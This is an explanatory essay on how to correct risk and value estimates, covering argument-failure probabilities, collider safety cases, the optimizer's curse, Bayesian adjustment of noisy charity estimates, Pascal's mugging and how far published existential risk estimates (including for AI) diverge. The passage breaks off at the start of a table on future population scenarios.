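Nobody has counted the flawed risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at mistakes in other fields. Journals had retracted, or formally withdrawn, about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in every 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, although they know that a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues think that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than this, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one in a thousand chance of error for each simple calculation.

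These figures are only a loose guide to P(¬A), which should count only mistakes serious enough to make the conclusion unreliable. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, but most of the mistakes were in rounding or copying, which rarely change a conclusion about whether an experiment is safe. However, journals retract a paper only after someone notices the flaw, so there are more serious flaws than retractions.

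Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

If these chances are 99.9, 99 and 99.9 percent, the argument has about a 1.2 percent chance of failing. Each part has failed in practice. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside.

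P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder to estimate. We can learn little from a count of past mistakes about what would happen if a particular argument turned out to be wrong. The correction is proportional to this number, so the corrected probability is also a rough guess. If P(X|¬A) were one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, the corrected figure in the example would be about 11 in a billion instead of one in a million.

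### The safety of particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides beams of particles at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions might create a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 calculation put this risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Cosmic rays collide in space all the time, and if they produced dangerous clumps, stars would absorb the clumps and explode more often than astronomers observe.

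According to Ord and colleagues, this argument takes around 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk. An error in the argument would not necessarily mean a disaster, but for the reported figure to remain roughly right, the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong, P(X|¬A), would have to be below one in a million.

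The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people would find that their own planet had survived even if most planets had not. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. The argument was flawed but its conclusion was still right, which is some reason to think that P(X|¬A) is low for this kind of experiment.

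The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva prompted similar fears about black holes. Ord and colleagues asked how small the unknown terms would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. Then

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) must be at most 1,000 / 6,500,000,000, or about 1.5 in ten million

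If the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given such a flaw, must be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a further argument. A physicist might supply one by arguing that the disaster requires several unlikely things to be true at once, and that a mistake in the safety report would not make them true. The limit of 1,000 deaths ignores future generations, and anyone who counts them would need P(X|¬A) to be even lower.

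Using several separate arguments can reduce the chance that they all fail. A 2008 study by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that tiny black holes would not destroy the Earth. First, several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. Second, any that did not decay could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. Third, if they did lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or others like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in 100 chance of failing and the three were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because the arguments rely on some of the same physics.

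### Objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument might just as well lower the probability of catastrophe as raise it. If the reported probability is one in a billion, however, it can fall by at most one in a billion but could rise a great deal, so almost any value of P(X|¬A) raises it. The same reasoning lowers probabilities very close to 100 percent, so an engineer who calculates a 99.9999 percent chance that a remedy will work should expect the true chance to be lower.

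Another objection is that the correction would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and that loss would be enormous. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way in which a pencil could do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. This works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. A difference of one in a trillion would mean 0.0065 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, which is too much harm to accept for the sake of dropping a pencil. But even a cautious person has no reason to think that the difference favours holding on to it. A collider is different because people can at least describe how it might cause a disaster.

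Ord and colleagues may also have made a mistake themselves. They consider a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and that people should take the reported one in a billion at face value. The probability is then

0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7

This is still a hundred times the reported figure. Being 90 percent sure that the correction is mistaken therefore reduces it only tenfold.

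### The optimizer's curse

When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder is often the one who most underestimated the cost. Economists call this the winner's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe a more general form of the problem. The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, and they call this the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the highest of the three will be 0.85 on average. A person who chooses the option with the highest estimate will therefore usually overestimate its value. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

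The curse is weaker when the options differ more, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they published a correction, because an error in their simulation had made the effect look too small. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the winner is on average 0.54 worse than its estimate, not 0.22 as first reported, and the best option wins 73 percent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average gap is 0.07 and the best option wins 98 percent of the time.

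Picking the highest of many estimates can create an apparent tenfold difference where none exists. Suppose a funder compares 30 equally good projects, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2. The highest estimate will be about two standard deviations too high, so that project will look about ten times as good as it is, even though nobody has made an unusually bad estimate.

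The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice. The mistake is to expect it to turn out as well as estimated. This holds as long as the estimates are about equally reliable. If some are much rougher than others, picking the highest can also lead to the wrong choice.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator comparing 30 projects whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimates were typically off by 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" projects and by 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. When the evaluator chose the project with the highest raw estimate, it was a speculative one 93 percent of the time, and in most cases the best-looking grounded project would have been better. Ignoring the speculative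 projects saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the best-looking speculative one.

The speculative projects were no worse on average, but the evaluator learned less from their estimates, so a speculative project that ranked first was more likely to have done so by luck. titotal notes that the result would differ if the true effects of speculative projects also varied more, as they may in reality.

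### Adjusting an estimate for its reliability

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky used restaurant ratings to illustrate his approach to rough estimates. One restaurant has three reviews averaging five stars, and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, although it is lower. A beer-ranking website applied the same idea with a formula that treated each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, a beer with three five-star reviews gets a rating of 3.97, and one with 100 gets 4.88.

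The same idea works for estimates of how much good a project does. It requires a *prior*, meaning what one would believe about the project before seeing the estimate. Let the prior be a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate x is the true value plus an error, which follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation e. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a true value t proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance of getting the estimate x if t is true:

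exp(−(t − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − t)² / 2e²)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve. Its peak is where the sum of the two exponents is highest, and setting the slope to zero there gives (t − m) / s² = (x − t) / e². Solving for t,

adjusted estimate = m + w × (x − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

The weight w is the fraction of the distance from the prior to the estimate that one should move. If the errors are as large as the real differences between projects, w is one half. If they are three times as large, w is one tenth. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) that remains after the adjustment is w × e².

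Smith and Winkler use this formula to correct for the optimizer's curse. In titotal's simulations, w is 0.8 for the grounded projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high to rank the same as a grounded one. With this adjustment, the evaluator picked a grounded project 90 percent of the time and chose correctly between the best-looking projects of each kind about 75 percent of the time.

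Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error is also X. Then w is 1 / (1 + X²), and the adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1)

The action is worth about 0.1 if X is 10, but only about 0.001 if X is 1,000. On these assumptions, a more extravagant claim should persuade people less, and multiplying it by a small number such as 0.01 "to be conservative" does not discount it nearly enough.

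Karnofsky did not want people to use the formula for every decision. He thought they could rarely put reasonable numbers on the prior or the error, and he used the mathematics mainly to support habits such as preferring conclusions backed by several unrelated lines of evidence. He said he was criticising explicit calculations built from guesses. Several commenters replied that this was an objection to calculating expected value badly, not to maximising it. Their reply is consistent with the formula, because a correct expected value already includes the adjustment.

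### A thousandfold estimate and a hundredfold one

Estimates of marginal value are products of several uncertain factors, so their errors are easier to describe on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the value of projects, measured in powers of ten, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical project is then worth 1, and about one in six is worth more than 10. Project A has an estimated value of 10³, with an error of two orders of magnitude. Project B has an estimated value of 10², with an error of half an order of magnitude.

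| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, in powers of ten | 3 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight w | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted median, in powers of ten | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Remaining standard deviation | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Adjusted median value | 4 | 40 |
| Expected value | 33 | 68 |

A looked ten times as good as B, but after the adjustment its median value is a tenth of B's. A's true value is higher than B's only about 16 percent of the time.

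In expected value, however, B is only about twice as good. The reason is that a bell curve on a logarithmic scale is lopsided on an ordinary one. If the true value may be ten times higher or ten times lower than 4, the possibilities are 40 and 0.4, whose average is about 20. The larger the remaining uncertainty, the more the high outcomes raise the average. If μ is the adjusted median and v the remaining variance, both on the logarithmic scale, then

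expected value = 10^(μ + 1.15 × v)

The number 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of ten. The remaining variance is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so A's expected value is more than eight times its median, while B's is only 1.7 times its median. Half of A's expected value comes from a 2 percent chance that it is worth more than about 280, and half of B's comes from a 15 percent chance that it is worth more than about 115.

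A funder who maximises expected value should go by the last row of the table and choose B, but the choice depends heavily on the prior. If the true values of projects had a standard deviation of 1.17 orders of magnitude instead of 1, A and B would have the same expected value. With a standard deviation of 1.5, A's expected value would be nearly five times B's, although its median would still be about a fifth of B's. A modest error in this standard deviation, which few funders ever write down, can therefore change which project has the higher expected value.

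More evidence helps A more than a higher estimate does. A's single estimate would have to be about 35 times higher for A to match B in expected value. But if three estimates, each with an error of two orders of magnitude, all came out at 3, A's expected value would be slightly higher than B's. With five such estimates, A's median would also exceed B's. Both results hold only if the estimates are independent, so that their errors do not share a cause.

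### The reply in defence of existential risk work

Karnofsky's argument seemed to undermine the case for existential risk work, whose estimated benefits are often enormous but based on weak evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) paid for Steven Kaas's reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). Kaas accepted that people should adjust noisy estimates but disputed how large the adjustment should be.

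He used an imaginary invention to show when Karnofsky is right. The invention is almost certainly worth either 0 or 1, with roughly equal probability, but has a one in 10,000 chance of being worth 100. An analyst investigates and gets the right answer half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. A report of 100 is therefore four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1. But even after such a report, the true value is still almost certainly 0 or 1, and the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54.

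Kaas's first objection is that the adjustment may count the prior twice. A careful analyst may already have lowered an estimate because it seemed too good to be true. Suppose the analyst of project A has done this and reports 0.6 instead of 3. A funder who applies the weight of 0.2 again gets 0.12, and the median is then three times too low. titotal gives the real case of GiveWell, which multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks a further correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake there, because the 0.13 already allows for a lucky result in the trial.

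Kaas's main objection concerns the shape of the prior. Karnofsky's first example has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. This prior makes a value of 10 about 10^22 times less likely than a value of 0, so hardly any evidence could establish it. Kaas argues that someone who gets such an estimate should start to doubt the prior. Carl Shulman had already made a similar point about actual charities. Vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich countries, but a normal prior would make such exceptional charities almost impossible.

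A prior on a logarithmic scale is less extreme, and Karnofsky's result about extravagant claims no longer holds under it. Suppose someone claims that a project is worth 10^10, with an error of ten orders of magnitude. With the prior used for A and B, the adjusted expected value is about 17. An average project from the same prior is worth about 14, because a few very good ones raise the average. The huge claim therefore adds almost nothing to the project's expected value, but it doesn't push it below average either.

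Kaas also tried a Pareto distribution, in which every project saves at least 10 lives per million dollars and the share of projects that save more than X lives falls in proportion to X^-1.5. One project in 1,000 then saves more than 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves more than 100,000. The larger figure is a hundred times the smaller but a thousand times less probable, so it contributes a tenth as much to expected value before anyone looks at the evidence. Evidence can easily make up a factor of ten. For example, a person who meets a friend in a foreign city recognises them at once, though the odds against meeting them there may have been billions to one.

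Karnofsky expected his general conclusions to hold if the probability of an impact above X falls faster than X rises, and he considered whether it does the crucial question. Kaas's example meets this condition, but existential risk work can still come out ahead if the evidence for it is good enough. A funder therefore also needs to know how much faster the probability falls and how strong the evidence is.

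Kaas and Karnofsky disagreed less than Kaas's title suggests. A commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had claimed to show only that speculative calculations could not prove existential risk work to be the best cause, not that it was a poor one. Kaas agreed that Karnofsky had not called it a poor cause in general. Kaas also accepted that organisations probably overestimate their own effectiveness, an error that neither the prior nor the error term in Karnofsky's formula covers.

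### The mugger and the noisy estimate

The stranger in Russell's dialogue, who offers Pascal days of happy life for his wallet, turns out to belong to a gang. Its members ask each victim how likely the mugger is to be honest, then offer just enough to make the bet attractive. If Pascal says p, the mugger might offer 1.5 / p days, so that the offer always looks worth 1.5 days, while the wallet is worth one. The scheme works on anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how much a benefit can be worth, because the gang can always promise enough days to make up for a tiny probability. Pascal's friend hopes that Pascal can resist by allowing for mistakes in his own estimates.

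In Russell's simplest model, there are two equally common kinds of mugger, with a 10^-16 or a 10^-20 chance of being honest. Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random, so whatever he guesses, the mugger's average chance of being honest is about 5 × 10^-17. If he guesses 10^-16, the offer is really worth only 0.75 days and he should refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as many days, and the offer is worth about 7,500. Pascal should therefore refuse the muggers who seem more honest and accept offers from the ones who seem less honest, which Russell admits is bizarre.

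Russell then supposes that Pascal's errors follow a bell curve in log-odds, so that he is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Someone whose errors balance on this logarithmic scale will overestimate small probabilities on average, and expected values by the same factor. For example, the average of 10^-14, 10^-15 and 10^-16 is 3.7 × 10^-15, nearly four times the middle value.

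Pascal should not necessarily lower every estimate, because the right adjustment also depends on the prior, as it did for projects A and B. In one of Russell's examples, the prior is centred on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's error has a standard deviation of three. By the formula used for A and B, he should divide an estimate of 10^-10 by about nine and multiply an estimate of 10^-20 by nearly a million. He should lower estimates above the prior's average, about 4 × 10^-12, and raise those below it. This average is far above the prior's median because a few relatively trustworthy muggers raise it.

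The adjustment makes Pascal harder to rob but cannot protect him from every offer. It always divides the estimate by some finite number, so a mugger who knows that number can promise more days to make up for it. In Karnofsky's version, promising more doesn't help the mugger, because the error grows with the size of the claim and the normal prior makes huge values practically impossible. However, this version depends on a thin-tailed prior, which Kaas rejects.

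Russell's characters also imagine donors choosing between nets that prevent fevers and a speculative plan to build magical machines. These donors are honestly trying to estimate how much good each would do. Like most funders, they do not face a mugger who raises the offer until they accept, so a finite discount may be enough to change their decision. Russell suggests that such donors plan in advance how to discount their estimates, since a mistaken estimate will seem correct when they make it.

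### Choosing between the corrections

The argument-failure formula suits a probability calculated from a theory or model when that probability is smaller than the chance that the calculation is badly wrong. The weighted adjustment suits rough estimates that may be off by any amount, especially when a funder has picked the highest of many. Both combine an estimate with what one would believe without it. In the argument-failure formula, P(A) is the weight on the estimate and P(X|¬A) plays the role of the prior.

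But the first method averages probabilities, while the second, when applied to powers of ten, averages their logarithms. Suppose someone gives a weight of 99.9 percent to one in a billion and 0.1 percent to one in a thousand. Averaging the probabilities gives about one in a million. Averaging the logarithms gives about 1.01 in a billion, which is hardly a correction, so choosing the wrong method can change the result by a factor of about a thousand.

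The choice depends on what kind of mistake is likely. If an argument has a flawed step, the probability it gives may be worthless, and the true one could be much higher. If an estimate is only rough, the true value is probably near it. A safety calculation for a collider is more like the first case, and a guess at how many lives a charity saves is more like the second.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but said that the correct distribution in his paper's case was not log-normal. Karnofsky objected to Ord and colleagues allowing a 90 percent chance that their own method is wrong. He thought that such an allowance can sound very cautious and still make an extravagant claim look much better than it should.

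A LessWrong post by multifoliaterose, *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, describes an argument where this worry is more serious. Someone presents a model in which a project is 10^10 times as cost-effective as the best health programmes in poor countries. When a critic rejects the model, the person replies that it must have at least a one in 100,000 chance of being right. Even then, the project would be 100,000 times as cost-effective as those programmes in expectation. multifoliaterose is uncomfortable with this, partly because the same argument would support many conflicting projects.

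Both cases use the same formula, but Ord and colleagues can point to retractions and hospital errors to show that experts make mistakes in at least one case in a thousand. The defender of the project has no similar evidence that strange models are right at least once in 100,000 times. If more than 100,000 such models contradict one another, they cannot all have a chance that high of being right. The defender also ignores the project's effects if the model is wrong, which might be harmful.

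When both corrections apply to the same comparison, they often change the result in opposite directions. Suppose a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion, and a project's supporters say that ten million dollars would reduce the risk by 1%. Correcting the probability, p, may raise it a thousandfold. Correcting the fraction of the risk removed, f, will usually lower it, because the funder noticed this project partly for its high estimate.

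The two factors are also connected. If p rises from one in a billion to one in a million, almost all of the new risk comes from cases in which the report is wrong. The value of f that matters is therefore the fraction of the risk that the project would remove in those cases. Leaving a collider switched off prevents a collider disaster even if physicists have misunderstood the danger, but a safety device designed from the same mistaken theory might be useless. If the project removes a hundredth of the risk when the report is right but only a hundred-thousandth when it is wrong, its marginal value is

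L × (10^-9 × 10^-2 + 10^-6 × 10^-5) = L × 2 × 10^-11

This is only twice the value the funder would have calculated from the original report. Raising p without reconsidering f would have made the project look a thousand times as valuable.

The first correction can also bring back the optimizer's curse, because P(X|¬A) is a guess. Suppose a funder corrects the reported probabilities of ten very unlikely catastrophes that are in fact equally probable, and the corrected figures are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The highest will be about 35 times too high. The funder should therefore correct each probability for possible flaws first, then adjust the corrected figures for their imprecision before ranking them. The strength of the second adjustment should depend on how widely the guesses vary compared with the true probabilities. If the two vary equally, w is one half, and a catastrophe that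 looks a hundred times as likely as the typical one on the list is probably only about ten times as likely.

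## How far apart real estimates of probability and size are

How much a funder should adjust an estimate depends on how wrong it is likely to be. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against a record of past extinctions, but many people have estimated the same risks, so we can see how far apart their answers are.

If two people's estimates of the same probability differ by a factor of k, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √k or more. The larger error is exactly √k when the true value is midway between the estimates on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold disagreement therefore means at least one person is off by a factor of ten or more, though it doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because people can share a mistake.

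### Ord's estimates and their rivals

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years from a range of causes. His total is about one in six, assuming that people take the risks seriously and work to reduce them. If they carry on as before, he thinks the total would be about twice as high.

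Ord intends his figures to show only the right order of magnitude, and warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If a factor of 3 is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the ratio between two of his estimates would be at least ten times too high about 7 percent of the time. So if Ord is right about his own accuracy, errors in probability will seldom cancel a tenfold difference in size.

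Other people's estimates differ from Ord's by much more than a factor of three. Aird (2020) collected many of them in a database. The rival figures below come from James Fodor, who wrote a critique of his book, and from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong.

| Cause | Ord | Rival estimate | Whose | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 10% | 0.05% | Fodor | 200 |
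| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.0002% | Fodor | 17,000 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | Pamlin and Armstrong | 20 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% | Pamlin and Armstrong | 10 |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | 0.00003% | Pamlin and Armstrong | 330 |
| Asteroid or comet | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | Pamlin and Armstrong | 1.3 |

The estimates for asteroids nearly agree, probably because telescope searches and craters leave researchers little to guess. Geologists also have a record of past supervolcanic eruptions, but they can't tell from it whether civilisation would recover from one, which may explain the 330-fold gap between the supervolcano estimates.

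Some of the gaps arise because people are estimating different things. Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, while Fodor's figure for pandemics covers only extinction and his figure for AI covers only one way it might cause a catastrophe. Fodor also asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously, because he gave them mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord. Even so, if they were estimating the same thing for pandemics, one of them would be wrong by a factor of at least 130.

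The highest figure for AI in Aird's database is 50 percent, from the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris. That is five times Ord's estimate and a thousand times Fodor's.

Even estimates from a single source can differ considerably. In 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1 percent and a mean of 8 percent, so the choice of average changed the result eightfold. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a nuclear war, calculated that the risk of such a war reduces the value of the far future by 0.29 percent a year. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051 percent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failing to align AI would lose about 10 percent of the future's value, but he called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again.

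Aird also warns that the estimates are not very independent, since many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's figures or talked to one another. The estimates may therefore be closer together than if everyone had worked alone.

An estimate can also go out of date. In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. His estimate of the climate risk fell partly because scientists had learned that extreme warming was less likely than they had feared, though the climate itself had become no safer. Their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. His estimate of the nuclear risk rose because of events, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

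### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Aird's estimators answered slightly different questions at different times. A better test is to ask many people the same questions at once and let them argue. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and published the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

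From June to October 2022, 169 people took part. Eighty were experts on some of the risks or on existential risk in general, and 89 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events. They worked through four stages, and according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded them both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for some questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers.

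The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent. They disagreed more about extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts divided by superforecasters |
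|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey. The institute kept those questions out of the main tournament because it worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information.

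Most of these gaps are smaller than a factor of ten, and part of the disagreement can cancel out when a funder compares two risks. Experts thought extinction from AI was about 5.5 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and superforecasters thought it was about 5.1 times as likely. These ratios are close because the experts' estimates were higher for both risks, by a factor of seven or eight. The disagreement doesn't cancel out for AI and engineered pathogens, where the experts' ratio is 3 and the superforecasters' is 38, so the choice of group changes the comparison by a factor of about 13.

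The medians also don't show how much people within each group disagreed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that the lowest nonzero forecasts were lower for AI than for nuclear war, although the typical forecast was higher. Opinions about AI were therefore more spread out, at least at the low end. A forecast of zero can't be compared with the others as a ratio, and someone who believed it would refuse to spend anything on preventing the catastrophe, however large it would be.

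Four months of exchanging arguments for money did little to bring the experts and superforecasters closer together. *The Extinction Tournament*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, says the organisers had hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and arrive at figures both groups could accept. In most categories of risk, the groups did not reach such figures. If either group had lacked information that the other had, the discussion should have helped more. The remaining disagreement probably came from broader assumptions, such as how often predicted disasters happen, which are hard to settle with evidence about a single risk.

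One purpose of the tournament, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to see who predicts better, which could help settle the disagreement. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, so their records give a funder little help in choosing between 1 percent and 6 percent. Even if one group had clearly done better, it might have had no special skill at forecasting an event that has never happened.

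### Asking for odds instead of percentages

How a question is asked can affect estimates more than who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, close to the experts' answer. In a follow-up survey, it showed participants examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", and the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

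The second answer is 750,000 times lower than the first. The institute changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples, so the result does not show which mattered more. Either could explain the drop. People who give a percentage usually choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1. Examples of extremely rare events may also lead people to choose extremely small numbers.

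Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets alone at one in a million this century. The lower figure, 1 in 15 million for all causes combined, is fifteen times smaller than that, so it is not necessarily the more careful estimate. The respondents probably had no settled figure in mind and gave whichever number seemed to mean "unlikely" on the scale they were given.

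This was a survey of the public, and professional forecasters may be more consistent. But a funder who asks one expert only for a percentage cannot know whether a different question would have produced a figure a tenth as large, and asking for both forms takes almost no extra effort.

A more recent survey shows that estimates also depend a lot on what people are asked to assume. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They heard a roughly 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, the reviewer who had thought Carlsmith's estimates too low, followed by a longer discussion with a moderator. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk from AI was 70 percent.

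That is more than 180 times the tournament superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, but the audience answered a different question, about the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if nobody impeded the development of AI. Someone who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 70 percent to this question and 5 percent to the tournament's. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, so their median is a poor guide to what the public thinks, let alone to the actual risk.

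### How many people the future might hold

Estimates of size differ much more than estimates of probability, at least when they count future people. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom first describes a future he calls conservative, in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

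His larger figure, which allows for people who travel to other stars and for computer emulations of human brains, is 10^52 lives of a century each, or 10^36 times his smaller figure. Bostrom argues that even if this figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10^-20) is worth 10^20 lives. His inputs multiply to 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20, or 10^30, so perhaps he was being cautious. The extra factor of ten billion doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far greater than the number of people who have ever lived.

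Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations like these overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. He objects to the numbers, while accepting for the sake of argument that value adds up across people and that funders should maximise its expected total.

### Thorstad's three corrections

His first correction concerns the period that a risk covers. Bostrom's 10^-8 is a change in *cumulative risk*, the chance that humanity dies out at any time in the next billion years. If r is the risk in each century and there are N centuries,

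cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving them all, the risk per century, r, must be no higher than about two in a million. Many people who work on existential risk put the present risk per century between 15 and 20 percent. Thorstad argues that a reduction that sounds tiny would therefore require people to make every century about 100,000 times safer.

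This objection depends on the risk staying the same from century to century. Let S be the chance that humanity survives the rest of the billion years if it gets through this century. Lowering this century's risk by d raises the chance of the whole future by d × S. If later centuries are safe enough that S is 10 percent, a reduction of one in ten million this century gives Bostrom's 10^-8. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, S is smaller than 1 in 10^900,000, and no reduction in this century's risk could produce that figure. The first correction is therefore a disagreement about S, which nobody can measure.

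Thorstad's second correction is for *background risk*, the chance that something else will cause extinction even if the effort succeeds. His example is a study in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. In the most favourable case of one of their three models, the programme costs $18 for each year of life saved.

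| Assumption | Total risk of 20% a century | Total risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 | $18 |
| With background risk, if the programme makes every century safer | $7,100 | $18 |
| With background risk, if it makes only this century safer | $35,000 | $1,800 |

With a total risk of 20 percent a century, background risk makes a year of life about 400 times as expensive, and counting only this century's benefit makes it another five times as expensive. With a total risk of 1 percent, background risk changes nothing in this example, but counting only this century makes a hundredfold difference. The two corrections together multiply the cost by

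T × r

where T is the number of centuries in the original estimate, here 10,000. They amount to replacing a future of T centuries with one of about 1/r. Thorstad compares the results with about $100 for a year of life saved by the best health charities in poor countries. The original estimate looks better than that, and both of the fully corrected ones look much worse.

The same correction reduces the number of future people. Thorstad applies it to Bostrom's cautious scenario and to several used by Greaves and MacAskill:

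| Scenario | Original number of lives | With a 20% risk each century | With a 0.1% risk each century |
|---|---|---|---|
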